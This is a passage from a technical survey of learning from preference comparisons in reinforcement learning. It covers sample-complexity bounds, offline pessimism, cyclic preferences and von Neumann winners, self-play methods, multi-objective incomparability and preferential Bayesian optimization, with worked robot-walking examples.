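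ignoring logarithms. Here d measures how complex the reward function is, α is the smallest slope of the link function, and g is the error in rewards that the algorithm tolerates. This bound depends on the difficulty of learning the reward, not on how many episodes the robot needs. Asking about every trajectory would take far more answers, and fitting a complete reward model beforehand would require the robot to explore everywhere first.

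Learning from comparisons therefore takes only polynomially more data than learning from rewards, as long as α isn't tiny. For single steps with rewards between 0 and 1, the logistic slope is at least 0.20, so 1/α² is about 26. On the 25-square grid, getting within 1 point of the best possible return would then take about 26 million comparisons, before constants and logarithms. When whole trajectories are compared, 1/α² grows exponentially with episode length. Returns over ten steps can differ by 10, where the slope is 0.000045 and 1/α² is almost 500 million.

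The choice of reference makes this worse. A skilled robot will almost always beat a random trajectory, so once the policy is good, most answers fall on the flat part of the curve. Comparing good trajectories with each other would avoid much of this saturation. The interface also needs independent answers to the same question, and one person would probably repeat their first answer. Wang and colleagues describe a modified algorithm that asks a single question per round. In the case they analyze, the number of comparisons grows with d instead of d³, but it then also depends on how hard the transitions are to learn.

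The reduction fails if nobody knows the link function. Suppose labelers prefer outcome 1 to outcome 2 in 70% of answers, 2 to 3 in 80%, and 1 to 3 in 90.3%. The logistic link fits these figures with rewards of 0.85, 0 and −1.39. A link that rises in a straight line and then bends fits them equally well with rewards of 0.2, 0 and −0.3. Suppose the robot must then choose between outcome 2 for certain and a gamble with a 61% chance of outcome 1 and a 39% chance of outcome 3. The gamble is worth −0.02 with the first set of rewards and +0.005 with the second, so even unlimited answers can't determine which choice is better. (The published proof swaps the two probabilities, which would make the certain outcome better in both cases.) The wrong choice loses very little reward here, but links that differ more could lead to larger losses.

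Labelers who never make mistakes also defeat the reduction, as they did in the earlier gamble for a prize of 9 or 11.

### One verdict for many steps

The difficulty of dividing credit among steps enters implicitly through d, the complexity of the reward function for whatever the labeler compares. If each step's reward is a weighted sum of features, comparing whole trajectories adds no difficulty, because the return is a weighted sum of the feature totals with the same weights. But if each step's reward is a nonlinear function of that weighted sum, the return no longer has this simple form.

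Chen, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning*, prove that this can make learning exponentially harder. They construct a family of two-step problems with known transitions and rewards that depend on d features through such a curve. If the learner observes a reward after each step, existing algorithms get within ε of the best return after about d²/ε² episodes. If it observes only the total, any algorithm that reliably gets within 0.1 of the best return needs a number of episodes exponential in d. The learner's task then resembles searching for a small region with a positive score when the score is zero almost everywhere else. Until it finds the region by chance, it gets almost no information about where to look.

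This result shows that learning from a single total reward is harder than learning from a reward for each step. Both kinds of feedback are numeric, so the result does not show that comparisons are harder to learn from than numbers. Comparisons of whole trajectories should be at least as hard to learn from as totals, since Chen and colleagues regard them as a weaker form of the same feedback. Comparisons of single steps should avoid this difficulty.

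They also identify conditions under which a single verdict is enough. These involve the problem's *coverability*, C, which is the smallest number such that, for some fixed distribution over states and actions, no policy reaches any state and action with more than C times the probability that the distribution gives them. With S states and A actions, C is at most SA, because a uniform distribution achieves that. The two-step problems must have an exponentially large C.

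When C is moderate, the learner chooses a reward function and an estimate of long-run value together, favoring a high predicted return and penalizing a poor fit to the data. It follows the resulting policy for the first step and a fixed reference policy for the rest, then does the same with the first two steps, and so on up to H. Switching at different steps helps the learner work out which step deserves the credit. For comparisons, the labeler judges each of these trajectories against one from the reference policy. With either totals or comparisons, the method needs on the order of CdH³/ε² trajectories, ignoring logarithms and a constant that depends on the labeler's consistency. Here d measures the size of the function classes. This is only about H times as many trajectories as a comparable method needs with a reward at every step.

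The guarantees for online learning compare as follows, ignoring logarithms and constants:

| Method | Assumptions | Guarantee | Practical to compute? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dueling posterior sampling | Finite states and actions, additive rewards, linear link | Long-run regret S√(AT), with T in time steps | Yes, for small tables |
| *Dueling RL*, known transitions | d known trajectory features, logistic link | Regret κd√T over T rounds | No |
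| *Dueling RL*, unknown transitions | The same, with finite states and actions | Regret κd√T + H²√(SAdT) + H^(3/2)·S√(AdT) | No |
| Reward interface of Wang and colleagues | Finite states and actions, comparisons of single steps, known link with slope at least α | H²S²A²/(α²ε²) comparisons | Yes, for small tables |
| Method of Chen and colleagues | Bradley–Terry answers, moderate coverability, function classes that contain the true reward and value | CdH³/ε² comparisons | Not in general |

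The third row follows the theorem in *Dueling RL*. The abstract gives a smaller bound.

### Learning from recorded comparisons

All of these methods let the learner choose what to try next. A learner with a fixed collection of comparisons can't check a doubtful conclusion by collecting more, and a reward model that looks accurate may still lead to a bad policy. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) determines when this happens for rewards that are weighted sums of d known features.

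Let θ* be the true weights, θ̂ the maximum-likelihood estimate from n Bradley–Terry answers, and x the difference in features between the two options in a pair. Let Σ be the average of xxᵀ over the recorded pairs. With probability at least 1 − δ,

$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta-\theta^*)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat\theta-\theta^*)} \;\le\; C_0\,\kappa\,\sqrt{\frac{d+\log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

for some constant C₀, leaving out a small term that keeps Σ invertible. The left side is the typical error in the predicted score difference, averaged over the pairs in the data. It shrinks as answers accumulate, but it can hide a large error about something that labelers rarely compared.

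In an example adapted from theirs, a robot can walk in four ways. Leaning forward changes the true score by −1 and a long stride changes it by +0.2, so the best walk is upright with a long stride. Out of 1,000 comparisons, 999 are between two leaning walks with different strides, and one is between a leaning walk and an upright one, both with short strides. The labeler has a 27% chance of picking the leaning walk in that one comparison. If that happens, maximum likelihood gives leaning the largest weight allowed, say 2. The estimate is then off by 3 on that pair and, if we suppose the stride weight is exactly right, correct on the others. The typical error is only 3/√1000, or 0.095, but a robot that maximizes the estimated score will lean.

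A *pessimistic* learner scores each option by the lowest value that the data leave plausible:

$$\hat\theta^\top(\phi-v) \;-\; f\,\sqrt{(\phi-v)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(\phi-v)}$$

Here φ is the option's features, v is a baseline and f is a bound on the typical error. With f = 0.1 and the upright walk with a short stride as the baseline, the scores are:

| Walk | True score | Maximum-likelihood score | Pessimistic score |
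|---|---|---|---|
| Leaning, long stride | −0.8 | 2.2 | −1.0 |
| Leaning, short stride | −1.0 | 2.0 | −1.2 |
| Upright, short stride | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Upright, long stride | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.1 |

The pessimistic learner picks the best walk because it penalizes leaning, which rests on a single answer, by 3.2 points and a long stride by only 0.1. Zhu and colleagues prove that in their version of this problem, the maximum-likelihood policy falls short by at least 0.1 on average for any number of comparisons n. The pessimistic policy's shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Their simulations with 10 to 500 comparisons showed the same pattern.

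Pessimism works only if the data cover the good policy, meaning that the comparisons give enough information about the difference between its features and the baseline. Coverage therefore depends on the choice of baseline. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common features in the data, which in this example belong to the leaning walk with a short stride, since it appears in every comparison. With that baseline, standing upright becomes the uncertain choice, and the pessimistic learner keeps leaning whatever the single answer was. The theorem still holds, but its bound is too large to be useful.

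The result extends to whole trajectories if the learner knows the transitions, although the constant again grows exponentially with the length of the episode. If labelers instead compare single actions by their long-run value, the learner does not need pessimism as long as the data cover all the features well. How to be pessimistic when coverage is poor is an open problem, because the labelers' answers only allow bounds on the value of acting optimally after an action, not on the value of other policies.

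### An imperfect rater and further questions

If a dataset covers the good policy poorly, the obvious remedy is to ask more questions. Agnihotri, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *Best Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Feedback*, study how to do this when the recorded answers come from a rater of limited competence. They describe the rater with two numbers, the consistency β of the Bradley–Terry model and a measure λ of how well the rater understands the task. The rater judges by weights that differ from the true ones by Gaussian errors with standard deviation 1/λ. Repeated answers average out errors from inconsistency but not from misunderstanding, because the rater brings the same misunderstanding to every question.

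Their algorithm first uses the recorded comparisons to update its distributions over rewards and transitions. Then, much like dueling posterior sampling, it draws two possible sets of rewards and transitions, runs the best policy for each and asks which trajectory is better. After K episodes, it outputs the best policy for the most probable rewards and transitions. The learner is judged only on this final policy, so it can try bad policies along the way without penalty.

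The guarantee depends on how good a policy the recorded data alone could provide. Suppose that policy is within ε of the best with probability at least 1 − δ₂. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the final policy's expected shortfall is then at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\delta_2\, S^2 A H^3 + S A H^2 \varepsilon^2}{K}}$$

When the first term dominates, lowering the chance of a bad starting policy from 50% to 5% cuts the number of online episodes needed tenfold. Agnihotri and colleagues also report that telling the learner how competent the rater is substantially improves the final policy, and that the advantage over other methods grows as the rater approaches expert level. For larger problems they use an approximation, which beat existing methods on simulated control tasks and image generation.

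### From the theorems to neural networks

These proofs rely on assumptions that deep-learning methods rarely meet. Most require a known link function. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues found that rewording a question can change how people's answers relate to reward, so a link function measured with one set of instructions may not hold for another. If people make random mistakes in a few percent of their answers, the link function also changes, most of all at its flat ends, where inverting it turns small errors in the share of wins into large errors in the estimated reward.

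The proofs also assume that the true reward belongs to a known class, often weighted sums of fixed features. A neural network's features change as it trains, so the matrix Σ computed from earlier comparisons may not describe the current network's uncertainty. Zhu and colleagues leave open how to build a valid confidence set when the features change. In practice, researchers usually use an ensemble instead, which has the weaknesses already described.

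The third assumption is that planning is exact. Value iteration finds the best policy for a small table of states, but a walking robot needs an approximate algorithm, which may not find the best policy. Pessimism is also approximate with neural networks. Zhu and colleagues regard the common penalty for moving away from the original policy as a rough version of pessimism. But the theory supports a penalty computed from a valid confidence set, and the penalty that backfired for Tien and colleagues was not computed from one.

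Chen and colleagues also show that the common practice of fitting a reward model first and then improving the policy against it can fail, even when the learner explores optimistically. If the reward model is wrong, the learner may keep visiting states where it learns nothing that would correct the model, in the worst case indefinitely. PEBBLE and its successors separate the two steps and often succeed, perhaps because they begin with a period of unsupervised exploration.

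## What if preferences go in circles or people disagree?

Most of the methods so far assume that every behavior has a score and that people usually pick the higher-scoring one. No set of scores can fit labelers who prefer walk A to B, B to C, and C to A, because A's score would have to be higher than itself.

### Where cycles come from

Suppose three walks differ in how far the robot gets, how fast it moves and how stable it is:

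| Walk | Position | Speed | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

Suppose a labeler prefers whichever walk is better on two of the three features. The labeler picks A over B for position and speed, B over C for position and stability, and C over A for speed and stability. These answers form a cycle, even though the labeler follows a simple rule and makes no mistakes.

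Cycles can also appear when every individual is consistent. Suppose three people each care about only one of the features. The first ranks the walks A > B > C, the second C > A > B, and the third B > C > A. If they vote, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each by two to one. This is Condorcet's paradox, which Colaço Carr and colleagues give as a second reason why a reward function may not be able to represent preferences.

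Suppose 40% of a larger group care only about position, 30% only about speed and 20% only about stability, while the other 10% use the two-out-of-three rule. A random member of this group prefers A to B 80% of the time, B to C 70% of the time, and C to A 60% of the time. A group of only consistent people couldn't produce these percentages. Each person would hold at most two of these three preferences, so the percentages would add up to at most 200, but they add up to 210.

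If a program compares the three pairs equally often and fits a Bradley–Terry model, A gets a score of 0.41 and B and C both get 0. A policy that maximizes this reward always uses walk A, although people prefer C to A 60% of the time. Because the comparisons are evenly spread, the fit ranks options by their average win rate, which is 60% for A (the Borda winner) and 45% for the other two. Collecting more answers in the same proportions wouldn't change this ranking. But if the program compared A with C more than 2.5 times as often as it compared each of the other pairs, C would get the highest score, although it loses to B 70% of the time.

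### A mixture that nothing beats

Each of the three walks loses to another one, but a random choice among them need not. Suppose the robot uses A with probability 1/3, B with probability 1/6 and C with probability 1/2. Its chances of winning against each walk are

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{against A:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.5) + \tfrac16(0.2) + \tfrac12(0.6) = 0.5\\
\text{against B:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.8) + \tfrac16(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.3) = 0.5\\
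\text{against C:}\quad & \tfrac13(0.4) + \tfrac16(0.7) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5
\end{aligned}$$

A rival that also mixes the walks can't do better, because its result is an average of these three. In a three-way cycle, each option's weight is proportional to the winning margin between the other two. B's chance of beating C is 20 percentage points above even, C's chance of beating A is 10 points above, and A's chance of beating B is 30 points above, so the weights of A, B and C are in the ratio 2 : 1 : 3.

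In *Contextual Dueling Bandits*, Dudík, Hofmann and colleagues (2015) named such a mixture a *von Neumann winner* and showed that one always exists. This follows from a game in which two players each choose an option, possibly at random, and a labeler compares the two. Each player's payoff is their chance of winning minus one half, so one player's gain is the other's loss. By John von Neumann's minimax theorem, each player has a strategy that guarantees a minimum payoff, called the value of the game, whatever the opponent does. Both players have the same options and rules, so neither has an advantage and the value is zero. A strategy that guarantees a payoff of zero wins at least half the time against any opponent, so it is a von Neumann winner.

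If there is a Condorcet winner, it is also the only von Neumann winner. Duplicates affect the von Neumann winner less than the Borda winner. If the list had five identical copies of walk A, C would have the highest average win rate because it would face many copies of A, which it beats. The von Neumann winner would only split A's one-third probability among the copies. Dudík and colleagues consider this important because a large set of policies may contain many that behave identically.

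### One policy playing against itself

*A Minimaximalist Approach to Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Swamy, Dann and colleagues, 2024) proved that a single policy is enough to solve the game. The more obvious method, training two policies against each other, is often unstable with neural networks.

Suppose two identical learners start with the same mixture, and after each round both shift probability toward the options that do well against the other's current mixture. Because the game is symmetric, both get the same results, make the same change, and start the next round with the same mixture. The second learner is therefore redundant, and the first can respond to its own current mixture instead.

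When the three walks are equally common, A does best, winning 57% of the time against the mixture. As A becomes more common, C does well because it beats A, and then B does well because it beats C. The policy may keep circling, but its average over all rounds approaches a von Neumann winner. This holds for any *no-regret* algorithm, meaning one whose average shortfall relative to the best fixed choice shrinks to zero.

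Swamy and colleagues call their method SPO, short for self-play preference optimization. The practical version works as follows:

1. The program keeps a queue of the policy's most recent trajectories, typically 10 to 100.
2. The policy produces a new trajectory, and the labeler compares it with every trajectory in the queue.
3. The new trajectory's win rate becomes its reward, which the program divides equally among the steps.
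4. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm updates the policy with these rewards. The new trajectory then replaces the oldest one in the queue.

Dividing the reward equally doesn't change which policy is best, but it doesn't help the learner find out which steps mattered. The method also needs 10 to 100 comparisons for every new trajectory, so in practice the labeler would have to be a program or a model trained on people's answers.

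In theory, the error of the average policy shrinks in proportion to 1/√T, where T is the number of rounds. If one policy clearly beats all the others, the error shrinks faster, in proportion to 1/T, so allowing for cycles slows learning only a little when there are none.

In the experiments, programs supplied all the preferences, and the baseline was a Bradley–Terry reward model that the researchers kept updating during training. With three options and cyclic group preferences, SPO found the right mixture almost exactly, while the reward-model method usually settled on a single option. In another test, each final position of a four-legged robot lost to positions slightly farther around a circle, so the solution was to spread the final positions evenly around it. Over the course of training, the robot's final positions swept out full circles.

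SPO also learned at least as efficiently as the baseline when a true reward determined the preferences. It outperformed the baseline when the labeler wanted a high reward overall but a low one in the last quarter of the episode, a rule that no sum of per-step rewards can express. But when the researchers reversed some of the answers at random, SPO did noticeably worse than the reward model on some tasks. A reward model averages out errors over many comparisons, and SPO has no equivalent.

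Swamy and colleagues' algorithm and a different one by Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) are both called Self-Play Preference Optimization. Wu, Sun and colleagues chose the name independently and shortened it to SPPO in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*. Their algorithm looks for the same kind of solution but fine-tunes language models with its own loss. Colaço Carr and colleagues, however, use "SPPO" for Swamy and colleagues' algorithm.

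### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) presents a related method for language models. The method first trains a *preference model*, a network that takes two outputs and predicts how likely people are to prefer the first. Unlike a reward model, it can represent cycles. With enough data, its prediction for A against C also doesn't depend on how often people compared A with B.

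Training then searches for an equilibrium of the game, with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy. In each round, the policy plays against a blend of itself and the reference policy. Munos and colleagues prove that the latest policy converges to the penalized game's equilibrium at a rate of 1/T over T rounds, so training doesn't require storing or averaging earlier policies. The proof covers policies that store a separate probability for every output.

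Munos and colleagues tested the method on summaries of forum posts, with a larger language model as the judge. The judge preferred summaries from the best version to those from a reward-model baseline 60% of the time. They warn that this isn't a fair comparison, because the two methods relied on different fitted models. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) adapts the same kind of game to image generators.

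### Markov decision contests

When labelers judge whole trajectories, the best action can depend on everything the robot has done so far. SPO's theoretical version therefore keeps separate action probabilities for every possible history, which is impossible in a long task. The practical version uses ordinary policies without memory, and SPO's theory doesn't show that such policies are good enough.

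Colaço Carr and colleagues avoid the problem by having the labeler compare single steps, each consisting of a state and an action. Their *Markov decision contest* has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but replaces the reward with a *preference margin* M(z, z′) between two steps z and z′. The margin is positive if the labeler prefers z and negative if the labeler prefers z′, and swapping the steps reverses its sign. For example, it could be the probability that the labeler prefers z, minus one half. If M(z, z′) is the difference between the two steps' rewards, the contest is an ordinary reinforcement learning problem.

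Let x^π(z) be the share of time that policy π spends on step z in the long run, known as its *occupancy measure*. A policy π solves the contest if, for every rival policy π′,

$$\sum_{z}\sum_{z'} x^{\pi}(z)\,x^{\pi'}(z')\,M(z,z') \;\ge\; 0$$

In other words, if the labeler compares a random moment of π's behavior with a random moment of the rival's, the average margin doesn't favor the rival. The theory assumes that a policy's long-run behavior doesn't depend on where it starts, which rules out, for example, a robot that could get permanently stuck in either of two rooms.

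This definition makes memory unnecessary. A policy's result depends only on its occupancy measure, and a policy without memory can match the occupancy measure of any policy with memory. Suppose a robot spends 30% of its time at a junction, 10% turning left and 20% turning right, and chooses each turn based on its past. A second robot that ignores its past, turns left at the junction with probability 1/3, and matches the first robot's proportions everywhere else has the same occupancy measure, so it does equally well against every rival.

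The policy may, however, need to be random. In ordinary reinforcement learning, some deterministic policy is always optimal. But if A, B and C are three actions in a single state, with the margins from the earlier example, the contest's only solution is to choose them with probabilities 1/3, 1/6 and 1/2.

As before, there are too many deterministic policies to treat each one as an option: about 10^15 on a grid of 25 squares with four moves. Colaço Carr and colleagues instead search over occupancy measures, which only have to satisfy a few linear equations: the robot must enter each state as often as it leaves it, and the shares must add up to one. For a fixed x, finding the strongest rival is then a linear program. Replacing that program with its dual turns the whole problem into a single linear program:

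$$\max_{x,\,h,\,\kappa}\; \kappa \quad\text{subject to}\quad M^\top x + F^\top h \ge \kappa\mathbf 1,\quad Fx = 0,\quad \mathbf 1^\top x = 1,\quad x \ge 0$$

Here κ is the margin that x guarantees against every rival, Fx = 0 contains the equations for entering and leaving states, and h has one extra number per state because the rival must obey the same equations. With S states and A actions, the program has SA + S + 1 variables and 2SA + S + 1 constraints. For the 25-square grid, that is 126 variables and 226 constraints. A contest is more general than an ordinary reinforcement learning problem with a finite table of states, but it can also be solved in polynomial time.

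For larger problems, they propose *hedged policy iteration*, another form of self-play:

1. The learner computes the current policy's occupancy measure and adds it to a running average.
2. It computes a value Q for each action in each state. This is the expected sum of future margins if the robot takes that action and then follows the current policy, with each future step compared to a random step from the policy's own long-run behavior.
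3. It multiplies each action's probability by e^(ηQ), where η is a learning rate, and rescales the probabilities to add up to one.
4. After K rounds, it returns the policy that has the average occupancy measure.

The last step is needed because the policy may keep circling, as in the example with three walks. If the policies also don't repeat on a fixed period, the average margin of the best rival over the returned policy is at most

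$$4\,M_{\max}\,\tau\sqrt{\frac{\log A}{K}}$$

where M_max is the largest possible margin and τ reflects how long policies take to settle into their long-run behavior. The error therefore shrinks as 1/√K. With four actions, M_max = 0.5 and τ = 10, it would take about 55,000 rounds to guarantee that no rival wins more than 60% of the time.

The deep-learning version estimates these quantities from samples. Colaço Carr and colleagues compared two variants against SPO on 13 simulated control tasks, with ten runs per task and episodes of up to 2,048 steps. The second variant, HPI-Clip, limits how much the policy can change in one update. Eleven tasks were standard and used the difference in reward as the margin. The other two had cyclic preferences. In one of them, a high walker beat a fast one, a fast one beat a stable one, and a stable one beat a high one, so the solution was to spend a third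 of the time on each.

The researchers report that on 12 of the 13 tasks, the confidence interval for their method's learning efficiency was above SPO's or overlapped with it. An overlap isn't a win, though. Their appendix allows a stricter count:

| Variant | Interval entirely above SPO's | Overlapping | Entirely below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged policy iteration | 8 | 4 | 1 |
| HPI-Clip | 9 | 3 | 1 |

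Both variants were clearly better on the two cyclic tasks. However, they received a margin for every step, while SPO received one verdict per trajectory. Averaging the margins over longer and longer stretches shrank HPI-Clip's advantage on most tasks, which suggests that much of the advantage comes from more detailed feedback. People would find such feedback hard to give, as they would comparisons of single actions. The methods ranked similarly when they learned from a fitted preference model instead of the exact margins, but each model used 100,000 synthetic comparisons.

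### When neither option is better

The labeler with the two-out-of-three rule gave cyclic answers partly because the program required a winner for each pair. A is better than B in position and speed but worse in stability, so the labeler might prefer to say that the two can't be compared. The other two pairs involve similar trade-offs, and if the labeler calls all three pairs incomparable, the cycle disappears.

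Christiano and colleagues' program discarded pairs that people couldn't judge. Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026), in *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, treat such answers as information about conflicting objectives. Their labeler can prefer either trajectory, call them equal or call them *incomparable*. The answers depend on a separate utility for each objective, such as speed or safety. In a good model, the most likely answer should be a clear preference when one trajectory is far better on every objective, "equal" when the trajectories don't differ, and "incomparable" when each is far better on at least one objective.

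Drago and colleagues prove that, with two or more objectives, no model that meets these requirements can have a convex loss for every answer. Ordinary Bradley–Terry loss is convex in the difference in utility, so training can't get stuck in a bad local minimum when the reward is linear in its weights. But "incomparable" should be the most likely answer both when the first trajectory is much faster and less safe and when it is much slower and safer, while "equal" should be more likely in between. The loss for "incomparable" therefore tends to be higher in the middle than at either extreme, which is impossible for a convex function.

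Their own model gives each answer a score and converts the scores to probabilities in the same way as Bradley–Terry. Let δ contain the differences in utility on d objectives:

| Answer | Score |
|---|---|
| First is better | half the sum of δ |
| Second is better | minus half the sum of δ |
| Equal | α |
| Incomparable | β + γ√d × (standard deviation of δ) |

With α = 0.5, β = 0 and γ = 1, a trajectory that is 2 points better on both speed and safety wins 73% of the time. If it is 2 points faster but 2 points less safe, the labeler answers "incomparable" 82% of the time.

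If training finds the global minimum and utilities are linear in known features, the error in the predicted answers shrinks at least as fast as 1/√N, where N is the number of labels. If training finds only a local minimum, the error bound has an extra term that grows with the frequency of "incomparable" answers and doesn't shrink with more data. With two objectives, the researchers can avoid this extra term by solving a finite number of convex problems, but they know of no efficient method for three.

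Even perfect knowledge of the answers doesn't fully determine the objectives. With suitably varied comparisons, the answers determine the sum of the objectives, and therefore the policy that is best for that sum, however many objectives there are. If there are two objectives, the answers also determine each one, except for which is which and how strongly the two conflict. With three or more, infinitely many sets of objectives give the same answers. With two objectives, any policy that is best for some weighting of the learned objectives is also best for some weighting of the true ones, but with three this holds only for fairly even weights. These results assume a known number of objectives.

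### Objections to mixtures and majorities

A von Neumann winner guarantees a good average result before the random choice, but not afterwards. Once the robot has drawn walk A, most people would rather see C. The mixture can also be worse than a single walk at giving people what they like. In the example, always using A gives 40% of people their favorite walk and 20% their least favorite. Under the mixture, an average of 32% get their favorite and 32% their least favorite.

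Swamy and colleagues reply that a mixture doesn't leave the same group unhappy every time. People who care only about stability always get their last choice with walk A, but a third of the time with the mixture. People who care only about position get their last choice half the time under the mixture. Where possible, a better remedy is to let the policy's choice depend on information about the user, as Dudík and colleagues' full method allows, so that each group could get the walk it prefers.

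Self-play also offers minorities little protection. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) proves that, without a penalty for leaving the reference policy, Nash learning always picks the option that a majority prefers to each of the others, and produces a mixture only if there is no such option. A 51% majority with a slight preference therefore overrides a 49% minority with a strong one. Maximizing a fitted reward is no better, since it also tends to end in a single option. Adding the penalty keeps some probability on other options, but only in proportion to how common they were in the reference policy.

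### Are the cycles real?

Apparent cycles can be noise. If three options are equally good, the majority vote on each pair is a coin toss, and the three results form a cycle a quarter of the time. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes how to clean comparisons for training language-model reward models, treats cycles as inconsistent labels to correct or give less weight. If the options are nearly equal, mistaking noise for a real cycle does little harm, because any mixture of them is about as good as the best one. The greater risk is that self-play learns less well from unreliable answers in general, as it did in Swamy and colleagues' noisy tests.

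In theory, cycles should be common when there are many options. Liu and colleagues proved that in a standard model of random rankings with at least three labelers, the probability of a cycle approaches one exponentially fast as the number of options grows. With three labelers, the chance that some option beats all the others falls roughly as one over the square root of the number of options. But the model assumes that people's rankings are independent and that no ranking is too improbable, whereas most people would agree that a steady walk is better than a fall.

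Condorcet winners can be rarer than in the search-engine data described earlier. Dudík and colleagues repeated an experiment with random sets of ranking methods, replacing simulated ideal users, who examined every result, with simulated users who wanted general information on a broad topic. The share of sets with a Condorcet winner dropped rapidly as the sets grew. In over a million sets, however, the von Neumann winner was a small mixture, nearly always of one or three options and never of more than five.

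Under a Bradley–Terry model, the log-odds of the preferences around any loop of options must add up to zero. In the example with three walks, they add up to 2.6. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) found deviations from zero larger than sampling noise can explain in human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare chatbots' answers. The votes come from many people asking many different questions, so they don't show that any individual has cyclic tastes. Language models that act as judges can also be inconsistent. *Pairwise or Pointwise?* (2025) measured a cyclic-judgment rate of 10.8% for one small model.

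A nonzero sum doesn't require a majority cycle. Xing shows that it can arise when people share one consistent ranking but notice some differences more easily than others. Suppose A is better than B, and B is better than C, but only the difference between B and C is easy to see. People might then prefer A to either rival 60% of the time, but B to C 88% of the time. A beats both, yet a Bradley–Terry model fitted to evenly spread comparisons ranks B first because B has the higher average win rate. A is the von Neumann winner, so looking for an unbeaten policy can help even when nobody's preferences go in circles.

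There is much less evidence for robots. Both Swamy and colleagues and Colaço Carr and colleagues programmed the cycles into their tasks. Their results show that self-play can handle cyclic preferences, but not how often people have them when they compare two ways a robot could walk.

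## How can a continuous space be searched with comparisons alone?

When preferences follow a single score and the aim is one good design, the task is to search a space of settings. A walking controller might have adjustable stride length, speed and knee bend, and a person has to find the best combination by comparing two walks at a time. The earlier bound for continuous dueling bandits assumed only that nearby settings have similar scores, which made the search far too long for one person. Practical methods therefore assume more about how the score varies across settings.

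### One dial

*Golden-section search* can narrow down the best setting on a single dial from 0 to 100 if the score rises to one peak and then falls. It first compares the settings 38.2 and 61.8. If 61.8 wins, the peak can't be below 38.2, because the score would then fall all the way from 38.2 to 61.8. The search keeps the range from 38.2 to 100 and next compares 61.8 with 76.4. This spacing always lets it reuse one of the two old settings, so each comparison after the first requires testing only one new setting. Each answer shrinks the range to 61.8% of its length, and ten error-free answers leave 0.618¹⁰, or 0.8%, of the dial.

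A single wrong answer can discard the part that contains the peak, and the search never returns to it. Repeating every question and taking the majority answer reduces this risk. If each answer is right 80% of the time, Hoeffding's inequality shows that the majority of n independent answers is wrong with probability at most e^(−2n(0.3)²). Thirty repetitions bring this bound down to 0.45%, so with 300 answers in total, all ten majorities are right with a probability of at least 95%. Hoeffding's bound is loose here, and an exact binomial calculation shows that 15 repetitions, or 150 answers, are enough. Both figures assume independent answers, which one person is unlikely to give.

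The assumption of 80% accuracy is too generous near the peak, where the two settings are almost equally good. Suppose the score falls with the square of the distance from the peak, by 1 point at a distance of 10, and answers follow the Bradley–Terry model. The last column uses the earlier formula for telling a win rate from one half:

| Distance from the best setting | Difference in score | Chance that the best setting wins | Comparisons needed |
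|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 73% | 35 |
| 5 | 0.25 | 56% | 480 |
| 1 | 0.01 | 50.25% | 295,000 |

Halving the distance to the peak takes about 16 times as many comparisons. There is little reason to search further, since a setting 1 unit from the peak is only a hundredth of a point worse than the peak itself.

With several dials, the simplest extension is to search along one line at a time. Jamieson, Nowak and Recht analyzed such a method in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), for smooth scores with a single, well-curved peak. If every answer is right with a fixed probability above one half, the shortfall from the best score shrinks exponentially with the number of answers, T. If accuracy instead falls toward one half in proportion to the difference in score, as it does under Bradley–Terry, no method can guarantee a shortfall that shrinks faster than √(d/T), where d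 is the number of dials. Their algorithm achieves √(d³/T), up to logarithmic factors. They also showed that noisy numeric scores would not improve the dependence on T, so most of the difficulty comes from the flat top of the peak rather than the use of comparisons.

### Preferential Bayesian optimization

Line search throws away most of what the labeler has said. A comparison between two long strides also contains some information about slightly shorter ones, and *preferential Bayesian optimization* uses it by fitting a probabilistic model to all the answers so far. Each round has five steps:

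1. The learner treats the hidden score f as a random draw from a *Gaussian process*, a probability distribution over functions in which the scores of any finite set of settings are jointly Gaussian. A *kernel* gives the correlation between two settings' scores, which is high for neighbors and fades over a distance called the lengthscale.
2. It assumes that the answers follow Thurstone's model, with noise of standard deviation σ in each perceived score.
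3. It combines the two by Bayes' rule. The resulting posterior distribution isn't Gaussian, so the learner approximates it with one that is.
4. An *acquisition function* rates every possible pair of settings by how useful the answer should be, and an optimizer finds the pair with the highest rating.
5. The labeler compares the two, and the cycle repeats. At the end, the learner recommends the setting with the highest expected score.

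The usual approximation in the third step is Laplace's, which Menn, Kober and colleagues (2026), in *Local Preferential Bayesian Optimization*, describe in detail. It first finds the most probable scores for the settings tried so far by minimizing

$$-\sum_n \log \Phi(z_n) \;+\; \tfrac12\, f^\top K^{-1} f$$

where Φ is now the cumulative Gaussian function, z_n is the difference in score between the winner and loser of comparison n, divided by σ√2, and K contains the kernel's covariances. The first term rewards scores that explain the answers, and the second penalizes scores that jump between neighbors. The approximation is then a Gaussian centered on these scores, with a spread that matches the curvature of the function at its minimum.

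One comparison can change the expected score of a setting that nobody has tried. In a small example, settings A and B are far apart and their scores are uncorrelated, while C is close to A and their scores have a correlation of 0.5. Every score starts with mean 0 and variance 1, and the comparison noise also has variance 1. If the labeler prefers A to B, the expected score of A rises to 0.46 and that of B falls to −0.46. The expected score of the untried setting C rises to 0.23.

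These figures come from an exact formula in Wu and Gardner (2026), in *Knowledge Gradient for Preference Learning*. If μ is the current expected score and v is the variance of f(a) − f(b), then

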